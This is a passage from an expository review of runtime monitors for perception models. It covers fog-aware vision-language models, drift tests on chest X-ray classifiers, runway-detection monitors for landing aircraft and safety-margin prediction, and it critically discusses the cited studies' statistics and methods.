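A model also has to recognise when it cannot see. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) added artificial fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small models to identify a marked object from four options. They calculated the share of an object's light that gets through the fog as

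t = e^(−3.912 z / V)

where z is the object's distance and V is the visibility, the distance at which only 2% gets through. Accuracy fell halfway to chance at a visibility of 12 to 16 metres. At 2 metres the models were guessing, yet four of the five still gave their chosen answer an average probability of 0.68 to 0.84.

The models did much better when the options included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". They began choosing it slightly before their accuracy collapsed. When the extra option was "I don't know", one model began choosing it too late. The wording of the question is therefore part of the monitor, and engineers would have to validate it as they would a threshold.

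Even the better wording would not be enough for a fast car. Half of the photographs had a typical scene depth of less than 14 metres, so a model could often identify the object in fog that hid everything beyond 50 metres. These distances are approximate because another network estimated the depth in each photograph. A car at 90 km/h needs more than 80 metres to stop, so a monitor would do better to check how far ahead the road is visible.

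In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five larger models with glare, fog, motion blur and partly covered lenses. On questions about street scenes, glare cut one model's accuracy from 42% to 30%. It also made an uncertainty score worse at separating that model's right answers from its wrong ones, lowering the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.60. On questions from French driving-theory tests, accuracy hardly changed, but the score's AUROC was close to chance for every model, at 0.49 to 0.57. The stable accuracy is not very reassuring, because a model may answer many theory questions from general knowledge without using much of the image.

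*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes a check that falls between a written question and a novelty score. An engineer supplies a target, such as the features of a gripper holding an object, and the monitor measures how far the current features are from it. Several such checks can be combined into a rule over time, such as that the gripper must not drop the object before it reaches the deposit box. This gives the features a usable meaning, but someone still has to choose the distance that counts as a match.

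### Unusual features and different distributions

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to the usual methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A distance between features measures whether the features are unusual, but the user wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

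Their main target is networks trained only on the familiar classes. They accept that broad pretraining usually helps, but it did not remove the problem in their tests. They trained a linear classifier on labeled features from both familiar and unfamiliar classes to see how well the two could be separated. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier fell more than 5% short of perfect on a difficult set of new categories. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

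A more serious problem for Keser's approach is that the best score depends on which unfamiliar data will appear. Suppose familiar inputs have one feature that follows a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar inputs follow the same curve centred on 2. A perfect density model rejects values far from 0 in either direction and achieves an AUROC of 0.855. Rejecting only high values raises this to 0.921, but would fail badly if the next unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2.

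Li and colleagues found the same conflict with real features. When they made a density model of ImageNet features fit worse, it detected unfamiliar images better. Keeping only the most useful feature directions improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the directions that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

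Defenders can point out that some reported failures come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a benchmark whose supposedly unfamiliar images included one of the network's training classes. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. But that was a different benchmark, and the paper presents its finding as a complement to Li's argument.

A better reply is that a monitor should predict whether the car's network will make a mistake, not which distribution a frame came from. Dario and colleagues draw this distinction, following Guérin's team. But defenders who make this reply must show that their scores predict errors. Keser's filtering test showed only a modest link between scores and errors, and the YOLOv8 experiment showed almost none for its novelty scores.

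Training a monitor on labelled failures targets failure more directly, but it covers only the kinds of failure that engineers have collected. Li and colleagues see the same problem with adding an "anything else" class, because its examples would have to represent whatever the car meets later, and what is unexpected in driving keeps changing. For mild changes such as image noise, they would often rather have a network that copes with the change than a monitor that flags it. The same may be true of light fog, as long as the network does cope with it.

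## Chest X-rays compared in batches with a reference set

A radiology department can check whether this month's chest X-rays, taken as a group, still resemble those on which it approved its model. This is easier than judging only the current frame, as a car's monitor must. New scanners, different patients or a new disease can all cause the X-rays to drift from the approved set. As Guérin and colleagues argued, "out-of-distribution" also has a clearer meaning for a set of images than for a single one.

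Hospitals use this method mainly because they seldom learn quickly whether a model was right, and comparing two groups of images requires no diagnoses. In *CheXstray*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) note that confirmed diagnoses are rarely available in real time, and that asking radiologists to check every output would use up the time the model was meant to save.

### From two groups of images to one verdict

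*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes a procedure that much of the later work on X-rays follows. Software reduces each image to K numbers, which can be an autoencoder's code, the features of another network or the model's own output probabilities, and then compares the numbers for the new images with those for a reference set. Statisticians call this comparison a two-sample test.

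The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one of the K numbers at a time. Let F(z) be the share of a group's images with a value of z or less. The test measures the largest gap between the two groups:

Z = max over z of | F_ref(z) − F_new(z) |

Suppose a model gives five reference images pneumonia scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.90, and five new images 0.25, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. At z = 0.40, four of the five reference images are at or below z, but only one of the new ones is, so Z = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With groups this small, a gap of 0.6 or more would arise by chance 36% of the time. With 50 images in each group, the chance would be about one in a hundred million. For larger groups of n and m images, a gap is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds roughly

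1.36 √((n + m) / (n m))

This comes to 0.086 for two groups of 500 and 0.030 for two groups of 4,000.

Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. If a model reports 14 findings and the software tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so the p-value for each finding has to fall below 0.05 / 14, or about 0.0036.

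The alternative is to compare all K numbers together, which can reveal an odd combination of ordinary values. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this with a similarity κ that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = mean κ(ref, ref) + mean κ(new, new) − 2 × mean κ(ref, new)

If both groups come from the same distribution, images are about as similar across the groups as within them, and the result is close to zero. To test whether a larger value could be due to chance, software pools the images, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates, perhaps 999 times. The result is significant if few of these random splits give a value as large as the original.

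### How many images the test needs

Rabanser and colleagues altered small pictures of digits and everyday objects in ten ways, including adding noise, rotating them and removing some images from one class. Applying a KS test to the classifier's output probabilities for each class worked best overall, which is convenient because a hospital already has those outputs. The table shows how often the test detected a change.

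| Images in the new batch | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, all changes | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier outputs, all changes | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier outputs, large changes | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Classifier outputs, small changes | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Classifier outputs, only 10% of images altered | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |

The last row follows from simple arithmetic. If a tenth of the new images are odd and the rest are ordinary, then F_new = 0.9 F_ref + 0.1 F_odd, so the gap between F_new and F_ref cannot exceed 0.1, however odd those images are. Even with a gap of 0.1, a single KS test would need about 370 images in each group to detect them.

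One child's X-ray in a batch of 500 adult ones can change the curve by at most 0.002, so a batch test does not protect an individual patient whose X-ray is unlike the rest. Soin and colleagues add that a whole dataset can drift without containing a single outlier. They recommend setting aside the image when it is an outlier, and withdrawing or retraining the model when the dataset drifts.

Very large batches can reveal differences that don't matter. Rabanser and colleagues compared the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found a significant shift. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. A difference that large would arise by chance about three times in ten billion, but they judged it harmless to the classifier.

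### CheXstray's 30-day windows

Soin and colleagues built their monitor on PadChest, a collection of X-rays from a Spanish hospital, which includes the examination dates. Their classifier detects ten kinds of finding. They used the images from 2013 as the reference set and replayed those from 2014 as a live stream, comparing the latest 30 days of images with the reference set each day.

CheXstray combines three sources of information: data about the scan (such as the patient's age and sex, the view and the exposure), an autoencoder's code for the image, and the classifier's outputs. It calculates a KS statistic for each continuous quantity and a similar statistic, chi-squared, for categories such as sex. The researchers found p-values too noisy and used the statistics themselves. The overall score is

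MMC = Σ αᵢ (mᵢ − ζᵢ) / ηᵢ

where mᵢ is one statistic, with its sign set so that a lower value means more drift. The values ζᵢ and ηᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over windows from 2013, and the weight αᵢ depends on how closely the statistic followed the classifier's accuracy.

In one experiment, Soin and colleagues simulated a broken filter that let through side views, which the classifier had not been trained on. The classifier's AUROC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and the monitor's score fell to about −4. When only side views remained, the AUROC was about 0.75 and the score about −8. In another experiment, they added three children's X-rays for every adult one and gave the monitor no scan data. The score dropped sharply, while the AUROC for pneumonia fell much less. They argue that the alarm was still justified because regulators do not typically clear such models for children,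 and that seems right regardless of the classifier's accuracy.

Their main experiment is less convincing. They replaced the ordinary exams with ones the classifier had scored badly, and the drift score fell along with the AUROC. But they chose those exams based on the classifier's outputs, which are also an input to the monitor, and had used similarly chosen exams to help set the weights. Some of the agreement between the drift score and the AUROC therefore came from the way the experiment was designed. All three experiments also involved sudden changes, which are easier to detect than gradual ones.

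### The arrival of COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used the COVID-19 pandemic as a naturally occurring change in the data. They studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. They tracked a classifier's average AUROC over 14 findings and separately ran an MMD test on the classifier's outputs combined with an autoencoder's features. Each MMD test compared 500 recent images with 500 older ones, with a 30-day gap between the two periods.

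The average AUROC hardly changed during the first wave of COVID-19. The MMD test detected both the arrival of the disease and the end of the wave, though with a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking accuracy is a poor way to detect drift. They are right, but a hospital may reasonably care more about accuracy than about drift. A better argument for the drift test is that the AUROC covered only the 14 findings the model was trained to detect, so failing to identify a new disease did not lower it.

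Sensitivity varied a lot between patient groups. With 4,000 images in both the reference set and the new batch, the test detected the change when the researchers replaced 5% of the new images with images of patients aged 18 to 35, which raised that group's share from 6% to about 11%. For patients over 65, they had to replace 30%, which raised the share from 62% to about 73%. For men, they had to replace 40%, and with 500 images the test did not detect even a 50% replacement. A small hospital could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

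*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) tested a successor to CheXstray on all 90,581 chest X-ray studies from two years at Massachusetts General Hospital. The reference set was the last three months of 2019. The new score, which rises with drift, climbed rapidly from mid-March 2020 and never returned to its earlier level.

The alarm threshold, set in advance, was 10. None of the 234 windows before the state's emergency declaration of 10 March exceeded it, but consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 days, so these amount to only about eight separate months of evidence. The monitor missed 27 of the 479 later windows, evidently the earliest ones, so the alarm came about four weeks after the declaration.

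The table shows how often the AUROC for a finding stayed within its normal range, defined as three standard deviations either side of its average in the reference period.

| Finding | Drift score below 10 | Drift score 10 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 100% | 89% |
| Collapsed lung | 100% | 100% |

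The model's accuracy at detecting an enlarged heart fell and stayed low, but its accuracy at detecting lung opacity improved. Merkow and colleagues therefore call a high score a sensitive but not specific sign of a change in performance. A high score is a reason to check the model's accuracy.

### Averages that hide a failing group

An average over findings would have hidden much of this. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while the scores for individual findings changed more. An average over patients can also hide changes. If a model's error rate rises from 10% to 40% for a group that makes up 5% of patients, the overall error rate rises by only 1.5 percentage points, which a department could easily take for noise.

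Drift can also make the accuracy check wrong. In an example from Kore and colleagues, a hospital with mostly male patients checks its model each month on 90 men and 10 women. If the model is wrong for 7% of men and 20% of women, the measured error rate is 8.3%. If the patient population changed to 90% women, the true rate would be 18.7%, but the monthly check would still give 8.3%. With a drift alarm, the hospital would know to change its sample.

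Mistakes matter more if no radiologist looks at the image. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, an article about the United Kingdom, suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays that software has declared normal. It also calls for monitoring by patient subgroup. Random re-reading directly estimates missed disease, which no drift test can do, but a small sample will contain few patients from a rare group.

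### Changes in the images and changes in the outputs

Later work on X-rays qualifies the finding that classifier outputs are the best numbers to test. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, found that outputs were best at revealing a change in how common a disease was. But when the proportion of women changed, a test on the outputs of a pneumonia classifier detected less than 5% of the shifts, about what chance would produce at the usual significance level. When the mix of scanners changed in a set of 250 mammography exams, the output test detected 25% of the shifts, while tests on features from trained networks detected at least 80%.

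The reason is the loss of information described earlier. The patient's sex and the make of scanner are of little use in detecting pneumonia, so a pneumonia classifier's outputs may contain no information about either. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend combining the outputs with features from a network trained without diagnostic labels.

They also try to identify the type of shift, because each type needs a different remedy. They estimate the new disease frequency from the model's outputs, resample the reference set to match it, and repeat the feature test. If the difference disappears, only the disease frequency has changed, and adjusting the model's probabilities may be enough. If the difference remains, the images have changed, and that adjustment could make the model worse.

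A feature test is more sensitive partly because it responds to changes that cannot affect the model's output. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed this with two public X-ray classifiers in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*. They shifted the features in directions that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same to within 10⁻¹³. The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six trials, and the output monitor in none. This is the reverse of feature collapse, because the features change without changing the output.

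Those shifts were artificial, but ordinary image changes had a similar effect. The researchers altered X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the contrast. In the median case, over 85% of the change in the features was in directions with no effect on the five findings they studied. The feature monitor raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations and the output monitor for 52%.

Badea and colleagues then tested which signal best predicted the harm, measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth. The average movement of the output probabilities predicted the worsening with an error of 0.0068. Guessing the average harm from other kinds of alteration gave an error of 0.0148, and the feature signals did no better than that. For loss of AUROC, however, a feature signal ranked best, so a hospital has to decide which kind of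 deterioration matters before choosing a monitor. Both classifiers, with AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714, fell below the researchers' own quality threshold, but two better networks showed the same difference between features and outputs.

### Checks on the file's metadata

Medical images come with named quantities that road images mostly lack. In DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, each image has a header that records the type of scan, the body part, and the scanner's model and settings. Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *RAISE*, recommend checking these fields before a model runs, along with noise, motion and contrast in the image. They describe faulty input data as a common cause of unreliable performance after deployment.

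Such checks need little computation, work on a single patient, and make the cause of an alarm clear. If a chest model receives a knee X-ray, a rule on the body-part tag can stop it immediately, without first collecting 500 knee X-rays.

The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, uses rules based on scans' header data to route them to 17 in-house algorithms, which run more than 10,000 times a week in total. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that the clinic also uses KS and chi-squared tests to compare scan settings and patient data, and sends an alert when a new scanner model appears or a setting leaves its previous range. One algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed on scans from a new type of CT scanner. Staff traced the failures to large images and thin slices, and changed the rules to exclude images above 512 × 512 pixels and slices thinner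 than 0.5 millimetres. Until then, the algorithm sometimes ran for over an hour and then failed, when a specialist typically needed 44 minutes without it.

The simplest check, a weekly count of runs, showed that two algorithms had stopped receiving scans. In one case, somebody had changed the text description of a scan series, and the routing rule no longer matched it. The images were fine, so a test on pixels would have missed the problem.

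That case also shows a weakness of header checks, which is that they depend on accurate headers. Staff can enter the wrong tag, and some files have none. Even a correct header may not show the problem. An X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 can have the same scan type, body part and settings as one taken a year earlier, and poor positioning may not change any tag. For this reason, Soin and colleagues added image features to their monitor.

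A trial in the British health service suggests that image features can find such problems. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, replayed old chest X-rays through two commercial products at two hospital trusts. At one trust, a check on features from a pretrained X-ray model flagged 78 of 898 images, and about 90% of those had a real quality problem, most often poor positioning. The method for setting the threshold would flag nearly a tenth of the images at any hospital, so the number of flags is a poor measure of overall quality. The paper doesn't report how many of the other 820 images were bad.

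The researchers could not report this check for the second trust because the platform kept its raw data for only 30 days and they extracted it too late. Published evaluations of monitors in live use are rare. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 sources from many fields that present a monitoring approach or tool, and only nine of those sources evaluated it in live operation.

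### Choosing the reference set

The two COVID-19 studies gave different results partly because they used different reference sets. Merkow and colleagues kept theirs fixed at late 2019, so the score stayed high as long as the images differed from that period. Kore and colleagues moved their reference period forward over time. After a few months it consisted of pandemic images, so the test could detect the end of the wave as another change.

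A moving reference set suits a department that wants to detect recent changes. But it can miss slow deterioration, because each month may differ too little from the one before. A fixed set catches slow change if the model's accuracy on it is known, but it may keep triggering alarms about changes that staff have already examined and accepted. X-rays from three months of autumn and winter are also a questionable standard for July, when there is less flu.

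Hospitals that share a model have to choose between a common reference set and local ones. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) simulates four sites with 235 reference scans in total, 171 from one site and only 11 from another. Compared with the common set, the small site might seem to have drifted merely because it differs from the large one. Comparing it with its own 11 scans is fairer but much less sensitive. With 64 new scans, the KS gap would have to reach about 0.44 to be significant, compared with 0.19 for the full 235.

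Repeated testing adds false alarms whichever reference set a hospital chooses, and Kore and colleagues did not correct for it. At the 5% level, twelve independent monthly tests would give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without drift.

The Mayo Clinic bases its limits on scan settings on the data used to develop each algorithm, and the team may widen them once an algorithm has performed adequately with new settings. This keeps the reference set to settings where the algorithm's accuracy is known, but someone has to check the algorithm each time a new scanner arrives.

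## Runway detection with three monitors in series

Just as a hospital can read an X-ray's file header before it looks at the pixels, an aircraft can compare a camera image with what its other instruments report. Dario and colleagues use this in an experiment from April 2026 on finding the runway in landing images. They put three monitors in a row, each with its own question:

- Is the aircraft within the operational design domain (ODD)?
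- Is the image unlike the training data, or out-of-distribution (OOD)?
- Is the detector outside its model scope, so that its answer is probably wrong?

The first two monitors run before the detector and the third runs after it. An image has to pass all three. The experiment is useful mainly because it tests very different monitors on the same images, using the same measures of success.

### The landing task

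The eventual aim is to calculate the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) reports that a runway several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide, and that an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres.

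Dario's team tested only the first step, drawing a box around the runway. They used YOLOv5-n, a smaller version of a common object detector, and trained it on LARD, a collection of landing views made with Google Earth Studio.

Their ODD has four conditions. The runway has its usual markings, the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, the runway is fully visible, and the weather is clear daylight without fog or rain. The approach cone consists of six limits:

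| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Descent path | 2.2° to 3.8° |
| Angle to either side of the approach | Up to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with these limits. In operation, the readings would come from sources such as satellite navigation and motion sensors. A rule such as "reject if roll exceeds 10°" is easy to test, and Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify such monitors. The monitor checks only the cone, because the dataset has no weather information.

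Only 64% of the dataset's 12,212 training images were inside the cone. The researchers discarded the others and set some runways aside for validation, which left 6,410 images of 22 runways for training.

### Four statistics of an image

The OOD monitor doesn't use a neural network at all. Following a method that Christoph Torens and colleagues published in 2025, it calculates four properties of each image: brightness, saturation (how vivid the colours are), entropy and the amount of edges. Entropy measures how varied the pixel values are. If pₖ is the share of pixels with grey level k, the usual formula is

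H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

An image of a single grey has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8.

For each property, the researchers fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to the training images. They marked off the extreme values, such as the outermost 1%, and the monitor rejects an image if any of its four properties falls in that range. Fog typically makes an image paler and softens its edges, while sensor noise adds many tiny false edges, so both should push at least one property into the extremes.

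These are named quantities, so an engineer who sees a rejection can tell whether the image was too bright or had too few edges. None of them refers to the runway, though, so a plain image of farmland with no runway could pass all four checks.

The third monitor is a box monitor, which records the range of activity in the detector's last layer before the output. Dario and colleagues reserve the OOD label for monitors that read only the input, because odd activity inside the detector could come from an odd image or from a detector error on an ordinary one, and the monitor can't distinguish these causes.

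### What counts as an error

To decide whether a predicted box A matches the true box B, the researchers divided the area of their overlap by the total area the two boxes cover:

IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

They required at least 0.7, stricter than the usual 0.5. For example, if the true box is 20 pixels high and the predicted box is the same size but 4 pixels too low, the ratio is 16/24, or 0.67, and the detector has failed. An extra box anywhere in the image also counts as a failure.

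They then scored each monitor with three measures that Guérin's team had proposed in 2022, each a share of all n images:

- Safety gain = (wrong and rejected) / n
- Residual hazard = (wrong and accepted) / n
- Availability cost = (right and rejected) / n

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate. Availability cost is not tied to that rate, so a monitor can get a perfect safety gain by rejecting everything.

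### The ordinary test images

The first test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the detector had not seen. Without a monitor, the detector failed on 20.2% of them. (The paper also gives a recall of 78.1%, which would imply 21.9%, since every image contains exactly one runway. The difference is too small to matter here.)

With all three monitors, the safety gain was 0.097, the residual hazard 0.105 and the availability cost 0.311. Dividing by the number of wrong or right images makes these easier to interpret:

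| Monitors | Errors caught | Good images lost | Rejections that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 78% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 19% | 79% |
| Box monitor | 20% | 8% | 62% |
| ODD and image statistics | 37% | 34% | 79% |
| ODD and box monitor | 37% | 25% | 73% |
| Image statistics and box monitor | 35% | 25% | 74% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 76% |

The three monitors together caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all the images to do it. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed, compared with 20.2% of images without the monitors. This is a very small improvement for the loss of two in five good images.

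Most of the useful selection came from the box monitor, which rejected images with errors more than twice as often as good ones. The image statistics contributed almost none. Adding them to the other two monitors removed 18% of the remaining errors and 18% of the remaining good images, which is what rejecting images at random would be expected to do.

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since the combined gain (0.097) is not far below the sum of the separate gains (0.127). The monitors do mostly reject different images, but three unrelated monitors with these catch rates would together catch about 51% of the errors by chance, slightly more than the observed 48%. The result shows little overlap, but it isn't evidence that each monitor covers a kind of error the others miss.

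An ODD monitor is meant to keep the system within the conditions for which engineers have evidence, so judging it by the errors it catches is a little unfair. The detector failed on about 22% of the images outside the cone and 20% of those inside, so an image's position relative to the cone does little to predict failure. A certification authority might still want the aircraft to ignore a correct output from outside the cone, since nobody has shown that outputs there are generally correct.

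The image statistics rejected 19% of the test images. If the thresholds cut 1% from each end of each curve, they should reject at most 8% of images like those used in training. The excess may come from the new runways. The 22 runways are a small sample of the world's landscapes, and a desert airport could easily be brighter than all 22. Some test images also lay outside the cone, unlike the training images.

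The effect of the lost images in flight depends on whether they are consecutive. Dario and colleagues treat each image separately, so their results don't show whether they are. At 140 knots, the last 3 nautical miles take about 77 seconds. Losing scattered images would probably be harmless, but a landscape that is too bright for the monitor may stay in view for most of the approach.

### Noise, blur and fog

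For the second test, the researchers damaged the same images in five ways at three strengths. Position and attitude stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not respond to the damage. The table shows some of the results.

| Damage | Detector failed | Statistics: errors caught | Statistics: good images lost | Box monitor: errors caught | Box monitor: good images lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
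| Strong fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Light defocus blur | 25% | 30% | 35% | 22% | 11% |
| Strong defocus blur | 62% | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 17% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

Under the strongest noise, the detector failed on 81.6% of the images. The image statistics caught every failure, but only because they rejected every image. That is sensible at such a high failure rate, but much less so under light noise, where the statistics rejected practically every image although the detector was right on 68% of them. Synthetic images may have very little noise of their own, in which case even images from a working camera could fall outside the recorded range.

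Strong fog is the clearest example of a monitor detecting something other than what determines the detector's errors. The statistics rejected about 95% of the images, but the detector failed on only 29%. They rejected images the detector got right and images it got wrong at nearly the same rate, so they detected the fog but didn't indicate which foggy images the detector could handle. In light fog, they were slightly more likely to reject an image the detector got right than one it got wrong.

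Dario and colleagues defend the high rejection rates by arguing that such damage is rare in practice. A better defence for rejecting fog is that their own ODD excludes it. Rejecting every foggy image enforces the fourth ODD condition, which their ODD monitor couldn't check without weather data. A detector trained to identify fog specifically, as Tesla's apparently is, would enforce this condition more directly.

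The image statistics also missed medium frosted blur. They rejected about 19% of the images with this blur, the same share as of undamaged images, although the detector failed nearly twice as often on the blurred ones. This kind of blur mixes pixels with their neighbours, which probably leaves the overall brightness, saturation and entropy almost unchanged.

The box monitor did worst under noise, where it caught 6% of the failures and rejected 46% of the good images. Dario and colleagues suggest that such monitors are sensitive to whatever disturbs the detector, and they recommend filtering out damaged images first. Another, simpler reason may be that the monitor records the activity behind each box the detector draws, so it may have nothing to check when the detector draws no box. Noise could easily make the detector miss a runway entirely. Even on the undamaged images, the reported precision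 and recall imply that the detector drew no box in nearly half or more of its misses. As with the lidar detectors, a monitor near the output is least able to detect a complete miss.

The researchers did not test real flights. They left out LARD's real landing footage because they had trained the detector only on synthetic images. They also chose a small detector and very simple image statistics, and better versions of both would probably raise the scores. They conclude that availability with these monitors remains too low for safety-critical systems, and the figures support this.

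### Unusual images and wrong answers

The fog results illustrate the distinction that Guérin and colleagues draw between unusual inputs and inputs outside a model's scope. If Ω(x) is the right answer for input x, the scope of a model f is

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

A strongly fogged image is unusual, but it is inside the scope if the detector still handles it. An ordinary image is outside the scope if the detector places the box a few pixels too low.

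The scope changes whenever engineers retrain the detector, and it also depends on what they count as a correct detection. If Dario's team had required an overlap of 0.5 instead of 0.7, some of the failures would have counted as successes, with no change to the images, the detector or the training distribution.

The choice of target also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in 54 test scenarios and found that the rankings for detecting unusual images differed from those for detecting the classifier's errors. The box monitor was clearly the most cautious when they counted errors, but not when they counted unusual images. An engineer who chose a monitor from a table of OOD results could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

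They also suggest leaving misclassified training images out when building the boxes, an easy change that Dario's team adopted. Their classifier got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, and these images often had outlying features that stretched the boxes. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught slightly, from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

Nobody knows Ω(x) in flight, so any real monitor has to use a substitute, which can fail as the image statistics did. Guérin's argument is therefore strongest as advice on how to test monitors, because the right answers are available in a test and there is no good reason to measure a monitor against anything else.

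### Looking for the features of a runway

Valentin and colleagues propose a different substitute, which is to check whether the network has found the things it needs. Their network locates the four corners of the runway. It divides the image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers, which have no individual meaning. The researchers therefore looked for a dictionary of 512 recurring patterns, called atoms, such that each patch is approximately a sum of eight of them:

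z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂, with at most eight of the x's different from zero

The images came from a flight simulator and three satellite or mapping services, which show runways in visibly different styles. An atom counted as content if it appeared about equally often in all four sources, and as style if it was concentrated in one or two. In the examples shown, content atoms respond to runway markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, so this method gives some of the learned features usable names.

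The monitor then checks which atoms are present in the parts of the image that the network relies on. With aⱼ equal to 1 if atom j is present and 0 if not, the probability that the image is within scope is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ βⱼ aⱼ)), with b ≤ 0 and every βⱼ ≥ 0

These limits on b and β make distrust the default. Finding an atom can raise the probability but never lower it. Most monitors in the earlier cases work the other way and accept an image unless something looks odd.

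With only 34 of the 512 atoms, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, but the test was easy. The images it had to reject were crops with all four runway corners out of view, so the monitor had learned to recognise whether a runway was there. It may be useless when the runway is visible but the network places a corner five pixels off, which is the error that matters for the aircraft's position. The researchers also used crops of the same kind to fit the monitor and did not test fog or noise.

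It is also unclear whether relying on content atoms makes a network more accurate. The network put 82% of its weight on them and had an average error of 4.4 pixels. A version trained from scratch put 80% on them, a difference that could be due to chance, but its average error was 7.4 pixels. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't explain this gap in accuracy.

### Monitoring the safety property itself

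An unusual image or a wrong box in one frame does not necessarily endanger an aircraft. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) therefore propose predicting whether the system is about to break a stated safety rule, instead of checking whether its inputs are unusual.

The motivating example for this is a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. Changing the gravity and the length and mass of the pole produced movements unlike any from training. In many of these settings, a small neural network still kept the pole up, although an OOD monitor would have raised an alarm each time.

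In their main experiments, the rule is that a car must stay at least a distance c from every obstacle. A network predicts the car's path over the next five steps, and the monitor calculates the smallest margin along it:

ρ = min over the next steps and all obstacles of (distance − c)

Suppose c is 0.3 metres and the predicted distances to the nearest wall are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 metres. Then ρ is 0.1, and the car should be safe. But the predictions may be too high, so the monitor raises an alarm unless ρ exceeds an allowance C based on recent prediction errors. If recent predictions have overestimated the margin by up to 0.15 metres, the monitor raises the alarm.

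The allowance adapts as the car drives. The monitor aims for the allowance to be too small in only a fraction δ of steps, here 10%, and adjusts a working value δₜ after each step:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + 0.005 (0.1 − eₜ)

where eₜ is 1 if the last allowance was too small and 0 if it was large enough. Each failure lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next allowance larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when one step in ten fails.

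This rule is attractive because its long-run guarantee holds for any inputs, however unlike the training data. The guarantee is weaker over short periods: after T steps, the allowance will have been large enough in at least a fraction 0.9 − 21/T of them, which is about 80% for a run of 200 steps. It also applies only to the average over the run, so the failures can all occur at one sharp corner where the car is most likely to crash.

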